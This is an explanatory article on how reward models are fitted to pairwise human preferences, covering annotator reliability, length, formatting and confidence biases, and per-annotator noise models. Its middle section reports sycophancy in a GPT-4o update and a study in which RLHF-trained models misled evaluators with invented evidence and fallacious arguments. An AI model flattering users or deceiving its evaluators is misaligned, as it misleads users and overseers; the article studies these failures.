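# Annotator expertise and task difficulty in reward models learned from pairwise preferences

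## What does a standard reward model assume about the people who compare answers?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number rating the answer's quality. Developers use it as the training objective for a language model or another kind of agent when nobody can write the goal as a formula. They usually fit it to pairwise preferences, in which a human annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

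The method took its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They chose the clip that came closer to the goal, taking three to five seconds per pair, and about an hour of these choices was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Researchers soon applied the method to text. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), it is now one of several stages in language model training, along with fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Within that training, preference learning mainly covers style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

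### From choices to a score

InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, is still the best-documented case of collecting preferences for a language model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons because K answers form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Two contractors comparing the same pair agreed 72.6% of the time.

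Some interfaces also ask how strongly the annotator prefers one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the reply to a binary choice before training. Each training example then consists of a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong, because the chosen one only has to be better than the other.

To turn these choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model. It is much older than machine learning. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929, who wrote of the "playing strengths" of competitors, and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Give the two answers the rewards r1 and r2. The probability that an annotator chooses the first is then

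P = e^r1 / (e^r1 + e^r2) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. This allowed Ouyang and colleagues to shift the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

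Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For each pair it minimises the log loss

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the current scores put one answer 3 points above its rival. The loss is 0.05 if the annotator chose that answer and 3.05 if the annotator chose the rival. The gradient from the unexpected choice is about twenty times as large as the gradient from the expected one. The loss over many choices is lowest when the predicted share of choices equals the observed share. If 73 annotators out of 100 preferred the first answer, the best-fitting gap would be log(73/27), or about 1.

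Nobody collects a hundred labels per pair, though. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with public leaderboards that rank chatbots using the same formula. One such leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, whereas an answer in a reward modelling dataset is typically compared only once, with one other answer. The reward therefore has to be a function of the text that generalises from one pair to others. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. This network learns about correct and incorrect medical answers, for example, from many different pairs, each judged by a different person.

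The finished reward model then stands in for the annotators. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method that skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Its loss is based on the same preference model but written directly in terms of the language model's own probabilities, so the same assumptions about annotators apply. The β in its formulas comes from the penalty for drifting, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, and is unrelated to the β for human rationality discussed next.

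### One β for everybody

Sun and colleagues give one set of conditions sufficient for the Bradley-Terry formula to describe people's choices. Every answer has a single true utility. Each annotator perceives each answer's utility with a personal error and picks the answer that looks better. The difference between the two errors is drawn independently from the same bell-shaped curve, the standard logistic distribution, for all prompts and answers.

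The last condition is the demanding one. The curve is centred on zero, so errors favour neither answer. It also has one width, which means that a pharmacist and a passer-by misjudge a question about drug interactions by the same typical amount, and that both misjudge it by as much as they would a question about spelling. (The exact shape of the curve matters less. A Gaussian in its place gives Thurstone's model, with the same structure and slightly different numbers.)

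Research on learning goals from human behaviour makes the width explicit. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a person as Boltzmann-rational if the probability of picking an option is proportional to e raised to β times its reward. With two options and a reward gap Δ this becomes

P = σ(βΔ).

The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability that they pick the better option approaches 100%. If the two options' rewards differ by 1, that probability is 62% at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

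The formula has several justifications. Jeon and colleagues derive its Boltzmann form by assuming only that a person settles for an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin gives a smaller β. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes another reading, in which β stands for the effort a person can spend on finding out which option is better. This second reading is relevant to annotator expertise, since an expert needs less effort than a novice to find out.

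If everyone shares one β, however, it can be absorbed into the reward. With r′ = βr, σ(β(r1 − r2)) = σ(r1′ − r2′), which is the plain Bradley-Terry formula. No number of comparisons can therefore distinguish careful annotators judging small gaps from sloppy annotators judging large ones. The order of the answers is the same in both cases, and only the unit of reward changes. In practice, doubling every reward is equivalent to halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which developers have to tune anyway.

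Using the same β for all annotators is harmless if the assumptions behind it are true. It assumes that annotators are equally reliable and that their deviations from the true reward are random noise with no systematic lean, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Differences in reliability may not be visible in the data. If two answers have a true reward gap of 1, annotators with β = 3 pick the better one 95% of the time, and annotators who guess pick it 50% of the time. An equal mix of the two groups picks it about 73% of the time, as would auniform group with β = 1.

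### Why two people choose differently

Suppose a patient asks how much of a medicine is safe to take. One answer is short and gives the right dose, while the other is long and confident but gives the wrong dose. Three annotators all mark the long answer as better, but for different reasons. The first does not know the right dose and judges by what she can see. The second is a pharmacist who would have spotted the error, but he is on his ninetieth pair of the afternoon and reads only the opening lines. The third, also a pharmacist, notices the error but still prefers the long answer because it urges the patient to ring a doctor, which she thinks matters more.

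Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguish these cases. They regard carelessness as tractable. It comes from fatigue, time pressure and payment per item, and better working conditions or a second opinion can reduce it. They class missing knowledge as fundamental, at least on hard tasks, and cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. The two cases overlap, since a layperson with a day and a library could look up the dose, but this makes little difference when annotators spend only a few seconds or minutes on each pair.

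People can also disagree because their values differ, in which case nobody has made a mistake. A single reward function fitted to people who want different things ends up favoring the majority's preferences. It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement in actual datasets comes from values. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, against 72.4% on the groups used for training. The drop is small, so the reward models had not merely learned the quirks of particular people. But one company had hired all the contractors to follow the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how far the wider public would agree. The developers describe their target as the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

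Annotators also disagree simply because two answers are about equally good. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a lot of this disagreement even between annotators who understood the task the same way and were trying to be consistent, especially when the outputs were similar. The Bradley-Terry formula handles this case well because a small difference between the two answers' scores gives each answer a probability near 50% of being preferred.

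In 2017, Christiano and colleagues accounted for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. This changes the probability to 0.9·σ(Δ) + 0.05 and caps it at 95%, however large the gap. They reasoned that human raters make some errors at a constant rate, whereas in the plain formula the error rate falls towards zero as the gap widens. The modified formula still assumes the same rate of random answers for every annotator and every pair.

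### Reliability, expertise and judging difficulty

Three terms help describe what is missing. *Annotator expertise* is how well an annotator can tell which answer is better by their own values, either in general or on a given subject. *Judging difficulty* is how hard it is to see which answer in a comparison is better. *Reliability* is how closely an individual label can be expected to match what the annotator would choose with full knowledge, and it depends on both expertise and judging difficulty. By this definition, the pharmacist who knowingly ranked the advice to ring a doctor above the right dose gave a perfectly reliable label. Her colleague had the expertise but did not use it, so his label on that pair was unreliable.

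A comparison can be hard to judge even when the reward gap is large, though difficulty is easy to confuse with a small gap. Two correct answers that differ by a comma have almost no gap. The gap between a sound proof and a proof with one false step on its second page is very large, yet most annotators would do little better than chance at picking the sound one.

The standard model assumes that a label favours the better answer with probability σ(|Δ|), so reliability depends only on the size of the gap between the two answers. The formula has no term for expertise, and it accounts for difficulty only when hard pairs are also close in quality. Real annotators vary more than this. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained reward models on comparisons of summaries, agreement rates ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons,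 to about 85%. Taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Some of the errors were therefore individual slips that a vote can cancel, but voting does not remove errors that annotators share.

Leaving these differences out can distort how the model trades one quality off against another. Suppose that, by the annotators' own values, getting the dose right is worth 3 points of reward and a friendly tone is worth 1. Everyone can see tone, so on pairs that differ only in tone β is 3 and the friendlier answer wins 95% of the time. Few can check doses, so on pairs that differ only in the dose β is a third and the right dose wins 73% of the time. Most annotators chose well in both cases, but a model with a single β fits a gap of 3 for tone and 1 for the dose. If the two qualities add up, the model scores a friendly answer with the wrong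 dose 2 points higher than a curt answer with the right dose, when it should score it 2 points lower. Models that give each annotator or each comparison its own parameter are meant to correct this kind of distortion.

The standard model handles errors worse when most annotators share them. Horter and colleagues cite the Linda problem from psychology, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or to be both a bank teller and a feminist activist. Most people choose the second, although it cannot be more probable than the first. No positive β can describe this pattern, because a positive β always gives the better answer more than a 50% chance of being chosen. When the standard model is fitted to these choices, it assigns the wrong answer the higher reward, and collecting more labels from the same people only makes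 that estimate more precise.

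## Do preference labels reward accuracy or surface features?

Errors that most annotators share also occur outside psychology experiments. In preference data, they tend to follow surface features, which an annotator can see without checking the content, such as length, formatting or a confident tone. Favouring such a feature can be reasonable, since a longer answer often contains more and many readers find a list easier to use. It becomes a problem when annotators rely on the feature in a comparison they should have judged on the facts.

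### Length and format

Much of the early evidence on length came from reward models rather than from the labels used to train them. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and measured the correlation between an answer's reward and its length. The correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to open questions), 0.55 for preferences based on Stack Exchange upvotes, and 0.67 for synthetic conversations.

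Singhal and colleagues then trained language models against these reward models. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one) and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained between answers of similar length. The figure was 27% for the synthetic conversations and 53% for Stack Exchange. In another experiment, they replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. The resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with the learned reward. However, OpenAI models judged these comparisons in place of people, and the researchers warn that such judges may themselves favour length.

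The labels are much less biased towards length than the reward models are. In all three datasets the longer answer won only slightly more often than the shorter one. Some of the bias therefore seems to arise in training, perhaps because a network can detect length far more easily than correctness. On the WebGPT data, the reward model had apparently learned little besides length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced that dataset so that long and short answers won equally often, the correlation with length disappeared, but the model's accuracy in predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance.

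In *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones across 14 public preference datasets. Ten reward models also gave GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers average scores of 1.2, 3.2 and 4.1. But they argue that length mostly stands in for the amount of information. When they pasted the same answer three times in a row, GPT-4 as the judge preferred it to an ordinary answer less than half the time, although it should have won easily if length alone earned the preference. Reward models should therefore probably give length some positive weight, but nobody knows how much.

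Formatting is easier to isolate because a researcher can remove it without changing the words. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts with nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two models. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of the preferred answers and 4.5% of the rejected ones, while lists appeared in 39% of the preferred answers and 32% of the rejected ones. The gap in bold text was wider when GPT-4 judged answers for the AlpacaEval benchmark, with bold text in 43% of the answers it preferred and 17% of those it rejected. These figures don't prove bias, because a stronger model may write better answers and also use more bold text.

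Zhang and colleagues paired answers containing a pattern, such as bold text or emojis, with copies that had the pattern removed, using 200 pairs per pattern. A neutral scorer would choose the original half the time. Six of the seven models tested chose the version with bold text at least 77% of the time, and one widely used Bradley-Terry reward model did so 95.5% of the time. But the same reward model chose the version with emojis only 15% of the time. People did not judge these pairs, so the controlled evidence covers only model judges.

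Very few labels are enough to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair containing bold text or lists from a training set, then added back a small number of pairs that favoured the formatted version. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's rate of choosing lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. In a separate test with bold text, its rate of choosing bold answers rose from 57.5% to 88%. The bias was easy to instil in this design because the answers in each added pair differed only in formatting, and no other pair favoured the unformatted answer. Real datasets are messier, but one answer has more formatting than the other in far more than 0.7% of their pairs.

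### Confident tone and missed errors

Length and format reduce the weight of accuracy in the final score, but a confident tone can do more harm by stopping annotators from noticing errors at all. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 model outputs and another group to rate the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also agreed least about factual errors, which take work to find. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to spot.

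In a second experiment, the models were instructed to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Annotators saw 1,500 answers but not the instructions, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors whatever the tone, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. In one comparison, they reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, apparently because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

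Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and ratings of quality, but they could not tell whether an assertive tone raised the quality ratings or good answers sounded more assertive. They also concede that their own annotations are not a strictly unbiased reference. The models they used are now obsolete, but the result about tone concerns human readers, and there is no obvious reason to think that readers have changed.

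Annotators make other mistakes too. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) re-examined Anthropic-HH, a popular set of answer pairs that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored every pair with eight high-ranking reward models. None of the eight agreed with the human label on 7% of the pairs, and only one to three agreed on another 19%. Three new annotators then judged 160 of the pairs and explained their reasoning. They could also call both answers good or both bad.

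The causes of disagreement differed between types of pair. Where all eight reward models and most of the new annotators rejected the original label, 64% of the cases were mislabelling. In one case, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked what else might be fun, and the original annotator chose a reply that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing and hiking. Where the new annotators disagreed with each other, mislabelling accounted for only 2% of cases. Almost all the rest came from differences in taste, in criteria, or in the threshold for the same criteria.

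These percentages come from small samples. Yeh and colleagues call their eight reward models "gold", but nobody had verified the models' scores, and reward models have the biases described above. The method also misses any error that old and new annotators share. If none of them recognises a wrong dose, a label favouring the response that contains it will not count as mislabelled.

### How far the bias persists

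Developers now select training data to counter length bias, so correlations from 2023 may not hold for current reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. For each school mathematics problem, they used a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded correct answer nearly three times as long. If only correctness mattered, both correct answers would beat the wrong one equally often. The oldest model could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones at normal length, but it usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models had the opposite bias, scoring padded correct answers so low that short wrong answers sometimes beat them. Fein and colleagues link this opposite bias to training data that developers had selected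 to remove the preference for longer answers.

Reward models still favour confident answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers cut the accuracy of five reward models by 22.6% on average, and when both answers were wrong, all five favoured the one without the hedge. The models also rewarded wrong answers that agreed with the user. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Almost all of these tests use questions with a checkable answer, so they leave out the open-ended requests for which developers most need a reward model.

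*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar pattern with free-form replies. The study used prompts written to contain a user's mistake, sampled 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for a substantial share of the prompts, and this share was slightly larger when the user asked "are you sure?"

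Replacing human annotators with a language model does not obviously help. In Zhang and colleagues' data, format influenced GPT-4's preferences more than people's. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the open model Gemma labelled preferences guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

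Surface features are also linked to each other, so correcting one can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a small Llama model against a strong reward model. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and accuracy on open trivia questions fell. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes. The result comes from one small model with four training runs per setting, but it is a reason for caution about methods that remove length bias directly, such as that of Cai, Zhu and colleagues in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, because a shorter answer is not necessarily more accurate.

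### From biased feedback to misleading answers

One such failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

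The evaluations before launch did not catch the problem. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway because users had responded well. The case is weaker evidence about paid annotators, who follow instructions and judge answers to other people's questions. OpenAI also changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

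A stronger claim is that training on human feedback teaches models to deceive the people who evaluate them, without any developer intending it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with about 150 hours of human evaluation. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check a program. The researchers compared these verdicts with trusted "gold" labels. For the passages, the labels came from readers without a time limit, and for the programs, they came from a full set of tests.

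Training raised the evaluators' approval but barely improved correctness. On the reading task, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and by 6.0 points with one trained on judgements of similar answers. On the programming task, where the reward came from passing the two easiest tests, approval rose by 14.3 points. The evaluators also accepted more wrong answers. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, they judged 70.2% of wrong answers to be correct, up from 46.7%. In their comments, they described invented evidence and subtly fallacious arguments.

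In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the code behind these experiments and attribute much of the result to major bugs. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before passing them to the language model, so the model could only guess the answers to most questions. The reward model on the reading task did not receive the passage, so it could score how convincing an argument sounded but not check it. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll fixed these problems in one of the three settings and ran the training again, the reward and the share of correct answers rose together.

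The original team replies that truncation is common in practice, and that they withheld the passage to imitate judges who have no time to read a long document. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The experiment still supports a narrower finding, that when neither the model nor the scorer has access to the facts, training produces answers that persuade people without being right. It is unknown how often ordinary training comes close to that condition, and the numbers from this experiment are a poor basis for estimating it.

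### What pooling does to the weight on correctness

Most real datasets include some annotators who can check an answer and others who can't. The following example, which later sections also use, shows what the standard model learns from such a mixture. All the annotators have the same values: a correct answer is worth 2 more than a wrong one, and a long answer is worth 0.5 more than a short one.

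Annotators compare a correct, short answer with a wrong, long one. The true reward gap is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 in favour of the correct answer, so annotators who can check which answer is correct choose it with probability σ(1.5), or 82%. The others see only the length, so for them the gap is −0.5 and they choose the correct answer with probability σ(−0.5), or 38%.

The dataset also contains pairs in which both answers are correct and one is longer. Checking makes no difference for these pairs, so both groups choose the longer answer 62% of the time, which is σ(0.5). These pairs fix the fitted weight on length at its true value of 0.5.

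If half the annotators belong to each group, the correct answer wins 60% of the mixed comparisons. The standard model fits this rate with a single gap, which must be log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Length contributes −0.5 to that gap, so the weight on correctness must be about 0.9, whereas the true weight is 2. The table gives the result for other mixtures.

| Annotators who cannot check | Choices of the correct, short answer | Fitted weight on correctness |
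|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.9 |
| 72% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 47% | 0.36 |
| 100% | 38% | 0 |

When more than about 72% of the annotators in the example cannot check whether an answer is correct, the fitted model gives length more weight than correctness and scores the wrong answer above the correct one, even though no annotator wants that result.

Length keeps its full weight because every annotator can see it, like the friendly tone in the medicine example. The annotators value correctness four times as much as length, but the fitted model gives it only 1.8 times as much weight when half of them can't check correctness, and 0.7 times as much when 80% can't. Training a language model on the fitted reward therefore encourages length too much and correctness too little.

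The exact figures depend on which pairs the dataset contains. On pairs that differ only in correctness, annotators who can check the answers choose the correct one 88% of the time, and the rest do so 50% of the time. If the dataset contained only these pairs and half the annotators could check, the fitted weight on correctness would be 0.8 instead of 0.9, but the distortion would be in the same direction.

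Collecting more labels doesn't correct the estimated weight on correctness, which converges to 0.9 rather than 2. When half the annotators can't check the answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.3 with 100 labels on the mixed comparison, and from 0.86 to 0.94 with 10,000. The estimate does fit the labels, 60% of which favour the correct answer. A population in which everyone could check, but gave correctness a weight of only 0.9, would produce the same 60%. Lamparth and colleagues argue more generally that preference data leave the reward underdetermined at any sample size, so an irrelevant feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

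The two groups would differ slightly on other kinds of pair. For example, on pairs that differ only in correctness, the mixed group would choose the correct answer 69% of the time and the uniform group 71%. But the standard model has no parameter that can use that difference. When 80% of the annotators can't check the answers, voting slightly lowers accuracy, from 47% for a single annotator to 45% for a majority of three. Recovering the true weight requires more information than which answer was chosen, and the easiest information to add is usually a record of who gave each label.

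## How can a comparison model represent what an annotator knows?

If each label records who gave it, a model can estimate a number for each annotator along with the rewards. Researchers developed this method for crowdsourcing, where companies pay strangers online to compare documents or search results. The number can be the probability that the annotator reports a preference correctly, or it can multiply the difference in reward between the two answers. The two versions give similar predictions when the answers are close in quality, but quite different predictions when one answer is much better.

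### A chance of reporting the wrong choice

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed a model called Crowd-BT, which has two steps. The Bradley-Terry formula first produces a "true" preference for the pair, which favours the first answer with probability σ(Δ). The annotator then reports this preference with probability q and the opposite preference otherwise. An annotator can therefore choose the first answer by reporting a preference for it correctly, or by reversing a preference for the second. Adding the two probabilities gives

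P = qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)σ(−Δ).

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) calls this a correctness-channel model. It reduces to the standard model when q = 1. When q = 0.5, the probability is 50% whatever the gap, so the annotator's labels have no effect on the fitted rewards. Chen and colleagues call such an annotator a spammer. An example is someone who clicks without reading to get paid quickly.

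The "true" preference is itself random. When the gap is 1, a "perfect" annotator with q = 1 still picks the worse answer 27% of the time. The parameter q measures only the errors that the annotator adds to this randomness.

Rearranging the formula gives P = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)σ(Δ). As the gap Δ grows, σ(Δ) approaches 1 and P approaches q, so q is the upper limit on how often the annotator picks the better answer. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which is the same formula with q = 0.95 for everyone.

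When q is above 0.5, it can also describe knowledge. Suppose an annotator knows enough to judge 60% of the pairs and guesses on the rest. When the gap is large, she gets nearly all of the pairs she can judge right and half of the others, or about 80% overall, so her q is 0.8. In general, the share of pairs that such an annotator can judge is 2q − 1. An annotator who can judge every pair but presses the wrong button on 20% of them also has a q of 0.8.

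### A scale for each annotator

The other model lets the typical size of people's errors in perceiving an answer's reward differ between annotators. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, divide the error by a number specific to the annotator, written β here. If the errors are ε1 and ε2, the annotator chooses the first answer when

r1 + ε1/β > r2 + ε2/β, or equivalently ε2 − ε1 < βΔ.

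If the difference between the errors follows the standard logistic curve, this happens with probability

P = σ(βΔ).

This is the formula for Boltzmann-rational choice with a separate β for each annotator. Doubling β halves the typical error, so the model can give a pharmacist smaller errors than a passer-by in judging drug interactions. If the errors are Gaussian instead, this becomes a Thurstone model, P = Φ(βΔ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With β = 0.5, it gives 64% at a gap of 1 and 96% at a gap of 5, compared with 62% and 92% for the logistic version.

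Jin and colleagues argue that their model is the more natural extension because it attributes all the noise to errors in perceiving the answers. It also applies directly to rankings of several answers, such as those by InstructGPT's contractors, while Crowd-BT does not extend easily beyond pairs. Chen and colleagues criticised an earlier scaled model because it could not distinguish an annotator who answers at random from one who gets everything backwards. That criticism applies only if β must be positive, but Jin and colleagues allow negative values.

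### When a larger gap does not help

The table compares how often the two models expect an annotator to pick the better answer.

| Reward gap | Correctness channel, q = 0.8 | Scaled, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 80% | 92% |
| 10 | 80% | 99% |

When the gap is 2 or less, telling the two annotators apart would take thousands of labels. At a gap of 5, the first makes errors more than twice as often as the second.

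The scaled model suits qualities that the annotator perceives imperfectly. Someone with a poor ear for prose may misrank two decent paragraphs, but will rarely prefer gibberish to a decent paragraph. The model doesn't suit facts that the annotator can't check. Suppose one answer gives the right dose of a medicine and the other gives twice that dose. Changing the second answer to five times the right dose makes the reward gap larger, but someone who doesn't know the right dose will still be guessing. The scaled model predicts that anyone with a positive β will almost always choose correctly once the gap is large enough.

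Crowd-BT's ceiling fits this case better, but it applies to every pair. If an annotator's q is 0.8 because she cannot check doses, the model also assigns a 20% chance that she will misreport her preference between a polite answer and a rude one.

Knowledge that varies between subjects also puts a ceiling on an annotator's accuracy. A pharmacist might have a β of 2 on medical questions and 0 on legal ones, in a dataset with equal numbers of each. At a gap of 1, she would pick the better answer 69% of the time overall, which matches a single β of 0.8. At a gap of 5, she would pick it 75% of the time, but a β of 0.8 predicts 98%. The obvious remedy is a separate β for each subject, and Hosseini and colleagues describe earlier work on reward learning in which β depends on both the annotator and the context.

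There is little evidence for preferring one form to the other. When Chen and colleagues ranked passages by reading difficulty using judgements from 624 annotators, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of the pairs correctly, a scaled model 68.6%, and the standard model 68.2%. These differences are too small to decide which form to use for a task as different as judging chatbot answers.

### How much each label counts

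A model with a β for each annotator gives more weight to labels from annotators with a high β, although not on every pair. Let Δ be the current score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, so that Δ is negative when the label contradicts the scores. The loss for one label is −log σ(βΔ). Since the derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), the chain rule gives

d(loss)/dΔ = −β · σ(−βΔ).

Training moves the scores against this derivative, so for a positive β each label raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. The size of the derivative is β times the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. The standard model has only this probability, which measures how surprising the label is. The table shows the size of the derivative for several annotators.

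| β | Scores are equal | Label contradicts a gap of 1 | Label confirms a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.86 | 0.14 |

When an expert with β = 3 contradicts the current scores, her label moves them about four times as far as the same label from an annotator with β = 1. When she agrees with them, the model had already given her choice a 95% probability, so her label moves the scores less than anyone else's except that of the annotator who guesses.

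When the gap is close to zero, the value of a label for estimating it grows with the square of β. The label's Fisher information, which measures how much an observation narrows an estimate, is β²σ(βΔ)σ(−βΔ), or about β²/4 for such pairs. One label from an annotator with β = 3 is then as informative as nine from annotators with β = 1, or 36 from annotators with β = 0.5. This is a large gain if the β values are right, but if they are wrong, a few annotators whose values are too high can outweigh everyone else.

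In Crowd-BT, the size of a label's push is how much the label changes the probability that the chosen answer was the "true" winner. The same quantity appears in the rule that Chen and colleagues use to update scores one label at a time. Suppose the scores favour the first answer by 5 points and an annotator with q = 0.8 chooses the second. The probability that the second answer truly won rises from 0.7% to 2.6%, so the push is only 0.02, compared with 0.46 in the scaled model with β = 0.5.

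Under the correctness-channel model, the label is therefore treated as a slip, while under the scaled model it is evidence that the gap is too large. Treating it as a slip is sensible if the scores are roughly right. But if the reward model has already learned to favour long, wrong answers by a wide margin, a label from an annotator who spotted the mistake will then barely change its scores.

### Negative values

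A negative β describes an annotator who systematically chooses the worse answer. At a gap of 1, the probability of choosing the better answer is 27% for β = −1 and 5% for β = −3. Jin and colleagues derive the negative β by assuming that such an annotator scores an answer as C − r instead of r, where C is any constant. Comparing two answers cancels C and changes the gap from Δ to −Δ, which has the same effect as changing the sign of β. The size of β then measures how well the annotator can tell the answers apart, and its sign shows whether the annotator tends to choose the better one.

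In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) restrict β to values between −1 and 1, where −1 represents an adversary, 0 a spammer and 1 an ideal annotator. These limits only fix the unit of reward. In Crowd-BT, a q below 0.5 has a similar meaning to a negative β, and q = 0 gives the same formula as β = −1.

A label from an annotator with β = −1 has the same effect on the rewards as the opposite label from an annotator with β = 1. Reversed labels are therefore as informative as correct ones if the model accounts for the reversal. Besides malicious annotators, Chen and colleagues mention people who misunderstand the criteria, such as someone who picks the easier of two passages when the instructions ask for the harder one.

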